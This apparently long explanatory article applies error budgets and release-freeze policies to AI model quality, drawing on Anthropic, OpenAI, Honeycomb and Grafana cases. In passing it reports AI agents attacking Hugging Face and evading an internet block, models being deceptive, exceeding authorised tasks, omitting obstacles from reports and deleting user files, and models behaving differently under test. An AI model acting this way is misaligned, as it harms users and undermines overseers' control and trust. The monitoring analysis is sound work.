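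A well-chosen two-week window would detect this rise about as soon as a CUSUM would. However, its reading would stay high for days after a repair, while the operator can reset a CUSUM to zero as soon as they have repaired the fault. The CUSUM's reference value, like the objective, must stay constant.

Neither repair helps much with harmful outputs. The shortest useful window for these was 60 days, and a CUSUM would also take two months or more to detect a doubling in their rate.

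### Rules that run on every answer

A fixed rule that costs almost nothing to run can check all of the assistant's roughly 36,000 daily answers instead of 2,000. It might detect characters from the wrong alphabet, code that doesn't parse, or links to pages that don't exist.

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports a fault of this kind in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence, affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions. If a similar bug spoiled 0.25% of the assistant's answers, the judge would find about five more errors a day, which could easily be lost among the usual 20. Across all traffic, however, nearly four answers an hour would contain stray language. If the rule normally flagged one answer in 10,000, or about one every seven hours, the operator could react to the increase within an hour or two.

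A rule can treat a single case of a rare and serious fault as urgent. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI's model wiped users' home directories "in a handful" of cases. A burn-rate alert would not detect so few failures, but software that runs an agent's commands could check for a command that deletes a home directory and block it.

Rules miss any fault that nobody thought to write a rule for. A fluent paragraph that states the wrong dose passes every check on characters and links. The number of responses a rule flags also isn't the error rate, so the operator shouldn't subtract it from the budget. But a jump in that number is a reason to judge more responses immediately. If the operator judged 1,000 extra random responses during the bad release, it would find about 40 factual errors, where the objective permits ten.

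The same approach helps with harm. The filter in the stratified-sampling example caught 80% of harmful outputs. If the operator judges every answer that this filter marks, it expects to find about three harmful outputs a day instead of one every five days, and it can detect a doubling of the rate after about four days. That estimate holds only if the filter keeps catching the same share of harmful outputs. The operator would still miss a new kind of harm that the filter doesn't catch.

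### Test prompts as artificial traffic

Google suggests generating artificial requests for services that receive too few real ones. For an assistant, these can be fixed test prompts, like those a company can use to monitor a supplier's model. Software can grade the responses immediately. If 20% of the prompts normally fail, running 100 an hour produces 20 expected failures each hour, as many as a whole day's live sample produces at the permitted failure rate.

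Repeating the same prompts makes the test more sensitive. If the assistant nearly always passes the same 80 of 100 prompts and nearly always fails the other 20, the count hardly varies by chance, so even three or four new failures are worth investigating. But the result applies only to those 100 prompts. Google warns that artificial traffic covers a small part of what users can ask for, and that the gap is larger when a service has many internal states. This warning is relevant to assistants because a long conversation can be in a very large number of states.

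Google also warns that successful artificial requests can hide failures that affect only real users. Suppose the operator counts 8,000 test prompts in the same indicator as the 2,000 judged live responses. If the bad release makes 80 errors in the live responses and none in the tests, the combined error rate is 0.8%, and the assistant appears to meet its 99% objective. The tests therefore need their own indicator and alert.

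### Anthropic's postmortems

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of periods when Claude's answers got worse while its servers kept responding. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers three infrastructure bugs. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) covers three changes to Anthropic's coding agent and related products. These changes did not affect the model's API.

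| Fault | Effect | Began | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August 2025 | 4 September |
| Server misconfiguration | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | 25 August 2025 | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | The model sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | Late August 2025 | 4 to 12 September |
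| Less reasoning by default | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | 4 March 2026 | 7 April |
| Faulty clearing of old reasoning | Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive | 26 March 2026 | 10 April |
| Limit on the length of replies | Worse code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April |

The 2025 routing error at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the number of misrouted requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users were affected far more than others. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during the period had at least one misrouted message.

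Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback, and it didn't open an investigation until late August. Willison (2025) noted in *Anthropic status* that the company had already reported a separate bug, which affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows the case closed on 17 September, 43 days after the routing error began.

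Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It concluded that these evaluations were too noisy, and that they missed three bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. The bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed contradictory. When complaints spiked on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

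A behavioural error budget might not have caught the first bug either. Anthropic didn't publish how many misrouted requests received a bad answer. If the invented assistant normally erred in 0.5% of its answers, and misrouting caused errors in a tenth of the 0.8% of requests it affected, the error rate would rise to 0.58%. With 2,000 judged responses a day, detecting that rise reliably would take about five weeks, longer than the bug lasted. If 16% of requests were misrouted for a sustained period, the error rate would be 2.1%, and the daily alarm would probably go off on the first day.

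The operator could find the smaller fault much sooner by recording which server produced each response. About 16 of the responses judged each day would be misrouted, and over three days these misrouted responses would contain about five errors, compared with 0.25 at the normal rate. The main difficulty is that the operator has to compare many groups of responses, and some will look bad by chance.

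After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguished working systems from broken ones. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, and added a test for unexpected characters before each deployment. In 2026, however, neither its evaluations nor its employees' use initially reproduced the problems users reported. One of the three faults affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a test prompt sent in a fresh session could not have triggered it. The fault also passed human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's staff.

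Several weeks of internal testing showed no sign of harm from the length limit. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3% drop. If that means three percentage points, and the model normally fails the test 20% of the time, detecting the drop reliably would take about 1,600 independent prompts. For the change in default reasoning, by contrast, Anthropic's tests had already found slightly lower intelligence at the new setting, but the company misjudged whether users would accept the loss in return for speed. An objective agreed beforehand might have settled that question.

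Anthropic now intends to test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions on each model, and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. Changes that might reduce the model's intelligence will get a longer trial and a gradual rollout. A gradual rollout uses little of the error budget while evidence accumulates. If the invented operator gave the bad release only 5% of traffic and judged all of its roughly 1,800 daily answers, it would find about 70 errors a day, which would use 0.7% of the budget. A full release would use 14% a day.

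In OpenAI's Codex investigation, too, users complained before any problem appeared in the company's main product metrics. Tibo and his colleagues linked each user report to the hardware that had produced the answer and ran evaluations on every type of hardware. They found slight problems with some older machines, which they removed, but no single large fault. Fitch says they missed a bug that had shipped on 1 October 2025. The bug removed a setting that programs use to find their software libraries, which often slowed those programs drastically instead of producing a clear error. By his account, he reported the cause to OpenAI on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the bug shipped, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

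## What happens when the budget runs out

An engineer who gets an alert in time still needs to know what to do and have the authority to do it. Teams settle both beforehand in an error budget policy. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out one for Google's example mobile game. Most of its clauses have an equivalent for a language model, though several work less well there.

### The halt on releases

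If the game has exceeded its error budget over the previous four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases, including changes to data, until the game meets its objective again. Thurgood adds that the halt gives the team permission to work only on reliability and is not a punishment.

For an assistant, "all changes" has to cover more than changes to the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning setting and limited the length of its replies, and each change made Claude Code worse without a new model. The table shows one way to apply the clause.

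| Part | Example of a change | During a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A retrained model | Stop |
| System prompt (standing instructions the model reads before every conversation) | A friendlier tone | Stop |
| Serving settings | Less reasoning before each answer | Stop |
| Retrieval (the search that finds documents for the model) | A new way of ranking documents | Stop, but keep the documents up to date |
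| Filters | A new blocking rule | Allow stricter rules if over-refusal stays within its objective |
| Tools | Permission to send e-mail | Allow removals only |

Retrieval needs an exception to the freeze because frozen documents would cause errors. For example, an assistant would keep naming ministers who had left office.

The freeze can outlast the fault by weeks. Suppose the invented assistant normally errs in 0.5% of its answers, and the operator withdraws the bad release after a week. The total at that point is 13,750 errors. It returns to the permitted 10,000 only 24 days later, when enough of the bad week has dropped out of the four-week window.

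A more lenient policy, described in *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018), blocks releases only when the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the cause. In the paper's first scenario, half of a service's requests fail for an hour, which uses about 70% of the monthly budget for a 99.9% objective. Another team finds the faulty change and reverts it, so releases continue even though the budget is exhausted. If the cause stays unknown, releases stop until the outage falls outside the 30-day window. With models, the cause may usually stay unknown, because engineers can withdraw a bad version without learning why it was bad.

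A freeze can also cover work done before release. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused new model training for two weeks after its agents attacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and used the time to add monitoring and isolate its test environments. It paused training of its most capable models again in September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. The September pause ended after a fix, whereas Thurgood's freeze can end simply because time has passed.

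### Exemptions and deliberate misuse

Thurgood exempts security fixes and problems urgent enough that everyone drops other work from the freeze. For an assistant, such a problem might be a wrong medicine dose given to many people, or a trick that reliably gets past its safeguards. But an emergency fix also changes behaviour, and a hastily made filter may block nurses as well as people who intend to poison someone. The fix should therefore still be tested, even though it is exempt from the freeze.

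The policy then sorts missed objectives by cause. The team must work on reliability if its own bug or procedural error used up the budget, or if a postmortem (a written account of what failed and why) shows how to make the game less dependent on another service. For example, an AI assistant that guesses from memory when its document search is down could be changed to say that it can't check. The team may continue with new features if the cause was a company-wide network fault or a service whose team has already frozen releases. An operator that buys its model can rarely use the second exemption, because its supplier has not agreed to freeze releases.

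The team may also keep working on features if people outside the scope of the objective used up the budget, such as penetration testers hired to attack the company's systems. Read literally, this exception excuses the team from reliability work but doesn't lift the halt on releases. The equivalent for a model is the red team, which tries to provoke bad behaviour so that the developer can fix it. Its conversations with the model should not count against the error budget.

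Harmful outputs that members of the public obtain by tricking the assistant are harder to deal with. The harmful-output indicator counts them, so a weekend of attacks could halt the operator's releases. But a team that could exclude them would be tempted to call every embarrassing output an attack. The operator could keep counting them all and choose its response according to the cause. After an attack, it would release a security fix immediately, and allow an unrelated release if tests showed that it didn't raise the rate of harm.

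### Postmortems and escalation

If one incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must write a postmortem with at least one top-priority task that addresses the root cause. For the assistant, 20% of the factual-error budget is 2,000 errors, which the bad release makes in under a day and a half. The same share of the harmful-output budget is only 20 outputs. About one of those would appear among the judged responses, so a single confirmed case should be enough to start an investigation.

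Many model failures never become incidents. For example, an assistant can invent a few references every day without causing an outage. Thurgood's next clause suits such failures better: if one class of failure uses more than 20% of the budget over a quarter, the team must make it a top priority in the next quarter's plan. For the assistant, that threshold is about 6,500 factual errors of one kind in 13 weeks.

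When people disagree about the calculation or about what the policy requires, the chief technology officer decides. Disagreements will be more common over model behaviour than over server errors, because software records a server error automatically, while two clinicians can read the same reply and reach opposite conclusions. An executive who is also responsible for the launch date has a reason to accept the lower count of failures. The operator could let its head of safety stop a launch, and require the chief executive to put any decision to overrule this in writing.

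Whoever can halt work also has to be reachable. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026 an agent in training got around a block on internet access. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours.

Thurgood's policy also names its approvers and sets a review date about a year later. A year is a long time for AI models; OpenAI deployed four versions of GPT-5 Thinking between August 2025 and March 2026.

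### Why a freeze may not stop the failures

A freeze helps most when changes cause most failures, and Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes. Williams and colleagues found a weaker connection for OpenAI's models. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next, although the largest differences tended to come with a new model. OpenAI also adjusted its system prompts during each deployment, so a strict freeze might have removed some of the variation within deployments.

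The error rate can rise because the inputs change, even if everything else stays fixed. Suppose the assistant gets 0.5% of easy questions and 4% of hard ones wrong. If hard questions make up 10% of traffic, its overall error rate is 0.85%, which is within the objective. If a new school term raises their share to 30%, the rate rises to 1.55%, and freezing releases would not lower it.

A release freeze can block the repair. If an assistant steadily errs in 1.2% of its answers, waiting will never bring it back to 99% correct, and deploying the improved model that would fix it counts as a release. The policy therefore needs to exempt changes shown to lower the error rate on a sample of real requests.

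Tipton and Bramley's slow-burn scenario shows the same difficulty in ordinary software. A fault raises a service's error rate to 0.15%, against a limit of 0.1%. Engineers release a fix on day 16, but they have misidentified the cause, and by then two weeks of daily releases have made a rollback impractical. Releases stop on day 20, when the 30-day budget runs out. The error rate stays elevated until at least day 60, when the 90-day budget also runs out and executives assign more developers to the problem.

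### Rollback, restriction, filters and review

Rollback is usually the best response to a bad release, provided the operator has kept the old version running or can restart it quickly. It also brings back the old version's faults, and it doesn't help if the problem comes from a change in what users ask. Rollback is impossible once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as a reason for delaying such a model, saying that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*).

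Restricting a feature works when the failures are concentrated. Suppose medical questions are 5% of the assistant's traffic but account for 3,600 of its 12,000 errors in four weeks. If it stops answering them, 8,400 errors remain and the assistant is back within its objective, but it declines 50,000 questions. As a precaution, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers when it launched the model in September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). For the worst failures, such as the exposed contacts in Google's example, the operator may have to shut down the whole service.

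A filter leaves the feature available. The operator's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.995, so on 1,000,000 answers from the bad release it would block 32,000 of the 40,000 false answers and 4,800 good ones. The remaining 8,000 errors would be within the budget. But the operator would have to judge every answer before the user saw it. It also could no longer use the same judge to measure the error rate, because the errors that get through are the ones this judge misses. People or a different judge would have to find them.

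Human review is the slowest response. In the earlier stratified-sampling example, the filter marked 10,000 answers as risky over four weeks, including 80 of the 100 harmful ones. Reading them at five minutes each would take 833 hours, or full-time work for about five people, and users would have to wait for their answers. That delay may be acceptable for an agent that is about to delete a database, but hardly for a chatbot.

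### Estimating a release's cost beforehand

An operator can use the error budget to decide how large a trial of a new version to run, and for how long:

largest possible loss = share of traffic × answers per day × days until someone reacts

The assistant gives about 36,000 answers a day. Suppose the operator will accept at most 500 errors from a trial, which is 5% of the factual budget, and needs a day to react. The operator could then send 1.4% of traffic to the new version, because even if it got every answer wrong, it would make about 500 errors in that day. If it got 4% of answers wrong, it would make about 20 errors.

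Staged rollout is much less informative about rare harm. A trial on 5% of traffic gets as little traffic as the minority-language group, so the operator would again need 67 days to detect a doubling in the rate of harm, even if it judged every answer.

In a replay, the candidate model writes a new last reply to each of many recent conversations. This doesn't affect users, because they never see the replies. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this method deployment simulation and reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a replay predicted errors in 0.8% of answers, a miss of that size would mean a true rate of 0.53% or 1.2%, which is 5,300 or 12,000 errors in four weeks. Half of the forecasts would be further off. Replay can therefore identify a release that would exceed the budget several times over, but it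 can't show whether a release with a forecast close to the budget would exceed it.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues used replay to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the results with assuming that the new model would behave like the old one. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 but no better overall. Many rates had hardly changed, so the simple assumption was hard to beat. Eleven rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and replay was closer for eight of those.

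The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the true rate was 21 times as high, at 35.2. An objective that permitted five cases per 100,000 would have looked safe, but the model would have used seven times its budget. Most of the error apparently came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a different procedure for generating responses, which they have since corrected. They estimate that without any such differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

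Replay has an advantage over traditional tests because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly all traditional tests.

Agents need more care because an agent that repeats an old task could delete real files. OpenAI had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding tasks from its own employees. A third model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. With the fullest information about files and past tool responses, the simulated run passed as the real one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean the third model couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports a replay of more than 54,000 such tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for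 serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. An operator would also need the number of flags to work out how much of an error budget they would use.

OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. For the assistant, that rate amounts to five answers in four weeks. The method also replays only one response, so it can miss a model's effect on how users continue the conversation.

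### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually full account of the decision to launch, which Willison (2025) compared to a good outage postmortem. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and they did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in its launch process measured it. The company launched the new version because of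 the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user ratings were probably part of the cause. OpenAI had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes, which each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

An error budget built from the measures OpenAI had at the time would not have caught the fault, and one based on thumbs-down ratings might have shown an improvement. A sycophancy indicator probably would have caught it before the launch. Suppose an objective allowed 2% of replies to be sycophantic, and the update raised the rate to 6%. In 1,000 replies from the small trial, a good judge would have found about 60 sycophantic ones, when the objective allowed 20.

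The budget would have run out too late to prompt a response. OpenAI could tell by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. Four days at three times the permitted rate use only 43% of a four-week budget, so the halt on releases might never have applied.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and trial metrics look good. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress. This remedy differs from the reasoning behind error budgets. Google wanted a number to replace negotiation between people, whereas OpenAI had followed its numbers over the judgement of people who had noticed something wrong. A policy for model behaviour should therefore let expert testers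 delay a launch without a number, long enough to build the missing measurement.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking. It also did worse in two safety evaluations, which the original report did not identify, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Mint adds that the model had become less "lazy" on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

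This was a pre-release threshold, which applies to one version of a model before it has harmed any user. An error budget applies to a service and counts the failures users experienced under every version. Google's basic rule allows any release while budget remains. If the invented assistant had used only 2,000 of its 10,000 errors, the rule would allow a candidate expected to err in 3% of its answers, which would use up the remaining budget in about a week. A threshold would reject that candidate however much budget was left. The budget would refill as old failures left the window, but the candidate would still fail the test until someone changed the model.

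A threshold can also trigger action when a risk cannot be ruled out, whereas an error budget counts only observed failures. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it "cannot rule out" that the original GPT-6 Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and that it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

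Outsiders can hold a developer to a threshold only if there is a record of where it was set. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the model tended more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent, but released it. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November 2026, performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Reporting to users was also one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. GPT-6.2 Astra's fault may have been much milder, and outsiders could check this if OpenAI set each limit as a dated number before testing.

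### Gaming the measure

A policy that can stop a launch gives people a reason to alter the measurement. The easiest way is to narrow the definition of failure, for example by deciding that only wrong numbers and dates count as factual errors. The policy can require that when the definition changes, the stricter of the old and new versions controls releases until a full window has passed.

A team can also avoid a freeze by judging fewer responses. Suppose the policy stops releases only when the operator is 95% confident that the objective has been missed, and the true error rate is 1.2%. With 56,000 judged responses, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.1% to 1.3%, so releases stop. With 5,600, it is about 0.9% to 1.5%, so they continue. To prevent this, the policy could set a minimum sample size and, when a team judges fewer responses than that, compare the upper end of the interval with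 the objective. A team with a true error rate of 0.9% would then risk a freeze if it judged 5,600 responses, but would usually avoid one if it judged 56,000.

Selective checking is harder to notice because it looks like diligence. Under Thurgood's policy, the team may ignore misclassified errors that affected no users, but it must act on missed errors that would have exhausted the budget. Suppose the judge flags 26 of 2,000 responses, of which 16 are real errors, and misses four other errors. A team that rechecks only the flagged responses will remove the ten false flags and report an error rate of 0.8%, although the true rate is 1.0%. To catch missed errors, the team also has to recheck some unflagged responses.

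The simplest way to get around a freeze is to loosen the objective. If someone changed the target from 99% to 98.5%, which permits 15,000 errors, releases of the frozen assistant with 13,750 errors could resume immediately. A looser target can be justified, so the policy should allow the change, but only after the freeze has ended and with a written reason and a named executive's signature. Public records also help. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a change log. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts and grading instructions before looking at the live results for GPT-5.4. They also disclosed that the forecasts included a software update made after the model's release, which readers could not otherwise have known.

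Records can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing, so someone outside the team should also measure the model's behaviour. On a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite order in its own simulations. Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that others will install, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it noted that the models may have behaved differently because they recognised a simulation. Both results can be correct, since the tasks differed, but an operator that had only the first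 would have concluded that the problem was solved.

Outsiders can also replay public conversations. OpenAI tried this with about 100,000 WildChat conversations and five of its models. Williams and colleagues report that, across the GPT-5 models, such replays correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance, but not reliable enough to decide whether a particular release should go ahead.

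## Who has tried it, and what they report

Few companies appear to have published an account of holding a language model's output to an objective. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring applications, has published an unusually detailed one. In May 2023 it released Query Assistant, a feature that uses OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to turn plain-English questions into queries on the customer's data. Honeycomb built it because new users struggled with the ordinary query form, and people who couldn't write queries tended to leave.

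### What Honeycomb counted as success

The model replies with a short piece of structured text, which Honeycomb's software reads to run the query it describes. Honeycomb counted a request as failed if an error occurred while its software was calling OpenAI, reading the reply or running the query, and as successful otherwise. Honeycomb didn't need a judge because software can apply this rule by itself.

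| What happened | How the indicator counted it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's service was overloaded and returned an error | Failure |
| The reply contained no query | Failure |
| The reply was longer than the permitted length, so the query broke off | Failure |
| The query had a fault that Honeycomb's software repaired before running it | Success |
| The query ran but left out a condition the user had asked for | Success |

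A feedback box asked users whether they had got the query they wanted. One person who answered "no" had asked about something that failed, but the model's query had no condition for failure. The indicator could detect broken output, which a server's status code would miss, but it couldn't detect a query that didn't match the user's question.

The repairs can also hide misunderstandings. Honeycomb's COUNT operation takes no column, so when the model supplied one, the software deleted it and ran the query. A user who wanted the number of distinct values in that column would have received a count of all records instead, and the request would have counted as a success.

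Honeycomb set the objective for Query Assistant at 75% of requests over seven days, though it says most services aim for 95% or more. It chose the number after its own staff had used the feature, and because the feature wasn't critical to customers. The team got a message in its chat channel when the error budget was four hours from running out. If every request failed, a full budget would last 42 hours, so the message would arrive after about 38. That would be far too slow for a payment system, but Honeycomb's users could still build queries by hand. The company advises against paging anyone about such a feature, since the cause may be the supplier or a user deliberately trying to break it.

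### How the objective guided the work

When requests fail the objective, Honeycomb's product ranks the recorded details that those failures have in common. For Query Assistant, the most common detail was the error message. The most frequent error was a reply that contained no query, and another was a field called "value" where none was allowed. An engineer could then look up the users' inputs and the model's replies in those cases, and either reword the prompt or write code to correct the replies.

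ZenML's *Natural Language Query Interface with Production LLM Integration*, a summary of an account by Honeycomb's Phillip Carter, describes one such fix. Many users asked "what is my error rate", and the replies often failed in the same way. Carter's team changed the prompt, and the success rate rose by 6% within a week. The team released changes daily and compared success rates using the previous 24 hours of data, according to another ZenML summary.

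A day may be too short for that comparison. Honeycomb didn't publish the feature's traffic, but if it handled 400 requests a day with a 77% success rate, the rates on two days could easily differ by six percentage points by chance. The rates for two full weeks would differ by only about two points. If the 6% gain was in percentage points, the team could have been confident of it after a week at that volume, but not after a day.

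Honeycomb's *So We Shipped an AI Product. Did it Work?* (2023) justifies the objective as a substitute for regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. It argues that developers can't write these tests for language models as they would for most software. That claim seems too strong for this feature. Honeycomb had stored users' questions, and its software could detect immediately whether a query ran, so the company could have replayed a thousand old questions through every new prompt. This would have been cheap, because Honeycomb's OpenAI bill for the entire feature averaged $30 a month.

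Live traffic still has an advantage over replays because it includes requests that nobody has made before. One Honeycomb customer pasted in formulas written for a different part of the product. Others entered only a long identification number. Nobody had tested for either kind of input, but the model produced queries that ran.

Honeycomb had an SLO and an alert, and it used the SLO to decide what to repair. Its posts describe no rule for stopping releases when the error budget ran out, so it apparently had no error budget policy. At one point it had used more than half of the budget and saw nothing to worry about.

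### How far the success rate rose

Honeycomb raised its target from 75% to 80% after the first round of fixes because the feature was already above 75%. It then spent a few weeks repairing faulty replies, after which it reported that success was up "nearly 15%" since launch.

The success rate probably did rise a lot, but the often repeated figure of 94% is second-hand. It comes from ZenML and doesn't appear in Honeycomb's own posts. ZenML puts the rate at 76% to 77% at launch and about 94% later, which would mean the team had eliminated about three quarters of the failures. A gain of nearly 15% would take the rate from 76.5% to about 91% if it means percentage points, or to about 88% if it means a relative increase, though the rate may have kept rising afterwards. ZenML's other numbers also differ from Honeycomb's. Among new teams that used Query Assistant, ZenML reports that 36% went on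 to create complex queries and nearly 17% saved queries to a shared board, whereas Honeycomb gives 33% and 11%. The two may have measured different periods.

It is also unclear how much of the rise Honeycomb's engineers caused. At launch, the slowest 1% of requests to OpenAI took 30 seconds or more, and Honeycomb's software often timed out. By October, OpenAI had halved the average response time and cut the slowest times to a fraction of their earlier length. If timeouts counted as errors, as the definition suggests, the success rate would have risen even if Honeycomb had changed nothing.

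The objective's own contribution is even harder to isolate. Honeycomb recorded about two dozen details of every request, and a team with the same records but no target might have found the same faults. The records also revealed things that the objective couldn't. Teams with large, complicated datasets used Query Assistant the most, though Honeycomb had expected them to have little use for it. Their lists of columns sometimes exceeded what the model could read at once, so Honeycomb changed the software to send only the relevant columns.

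In October 2023, Honeycomb reported that 26.5% of new teams that had tried Query Assistant were still writing queries by hand in their sixth week, compared with 4.5% of those that hadn't. Keener teams were probably more likely to try the feature, which may explain some of the difference. The figures aren't evidence about the SLO, because they only compare teams that tried the feature with teams that didn't.

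### Grafana's separate budgets

Honeycomb's single indicator combined every kind of error. Grafana Labs, which also sells monitoring software, recommends a separate measurement for each behaviour. Its *What if your agent's hallucinations had a budget?*, written by Ivana Huckova and published in September 2026, gives five examples: groundedness (whether the agent kept to the information it was given), fulfilment of the user's request, toxicity, latency and cost. Each can have its own error budget, because an agent can succeed at one and fail at another. In Huckova's approach, a language model often does the judging, though a fixed text pattern is enough to detect a leaked password. For scores from 1 to 5, she suggests a cut-off of 4.

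Separate error budgets can add up to more failures than an operator intends. Suppose each of Huckova's five behaviours has an objective of 95%, and no conversation fails on more than one of them. A quarter of conversations could then fail on one behaviour while the agent meets every objective. An operator can guard against this by adding an objective for the share of conversations that pass every check.

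Grafana Labs' product instructions, *Set up and monitor online evaluation*, describe a tool that now has much of the method built in. The customer chooses which traffic to judge, what share of it to sample, and one or more judges. The tool can judge a single reply, a complete turn with all its intermediate steps, or a whole conversation. It measures the pass rate over a rolling 28 days, compares it with the target, and can send a burn-rate alert.

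Once an evaluation has at least 50 scores from the past 28 days, the product displays the current pass rate and fills in a recommended target. Fifty scores are very few. Even if all 50 pass, by the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. A customer who accepted a 99% target might use up the error budget in the first week without any change to the agent. The instructions also don't include a step for correcting the pass rate for the judge's mistakes. Customers can do part of this work themselves, because the product can collect both passing and failing conversations for people to check for judging errors.

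Some of the product's features help with problems that have misled other operators. When data is missing, its automatic analysis reports "no data" rather than zero, so if the judge stops running, operators are less likely to think the agent has stopped failing. The product also records the last ten changes to each evaluation and who made them, so a team can't easily loosen a definition unnoticed. But new evaluations score only new traffic, so an operator that changes a definition can't apply the new version to past answers. Deleting an evaluation also deletes its SLO.

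Grafana's instructions explain how to turn failed conversations into tests that run before the next release, but leave customers to decide when to halt releases. Grafana Labs' *How to build a trust platform for your agent* (2026) traces the company's interest to its own AI assistant, which went from an internal project to general release in a little over six months. As the assistant grew, reviewing changes to its prompt and tools became "a nightmare". That is a believable reason to want a measurement, but showing that error budgets improved the assistant would require before-and-after failure rates.

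### Other vendors' advice and engineers' examples

Arthur, which also sells tools for monitoring AI, disagrees with Grafana about scores. Its *Best Practices for Building Agents Recap* recommends that judges give only a pass or a fail, because a model asked for a score out of ten may give the same conversation a 4 on one run and a 6 on the next. This removes the need to choose a cut-off but probably not the inconsistency, since a judge that varies between 4 and 6 may also vary between pass and fail. An operator can check by having the judge label the same 500 conversations twice and counting how many verdicts change.

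Arthur's approach is closer than Grafana's to Google's original idea, because it lets the team keep releasing while failures stay within the budget. Its example is an agent that must achieve the user's goal in 95% of runs, though that figure is an illustration, not a result. Arthur also recommends a stricter groundedness target for an agent that handles refunds than for one that drafts internal documents. These recommendations are sensible.

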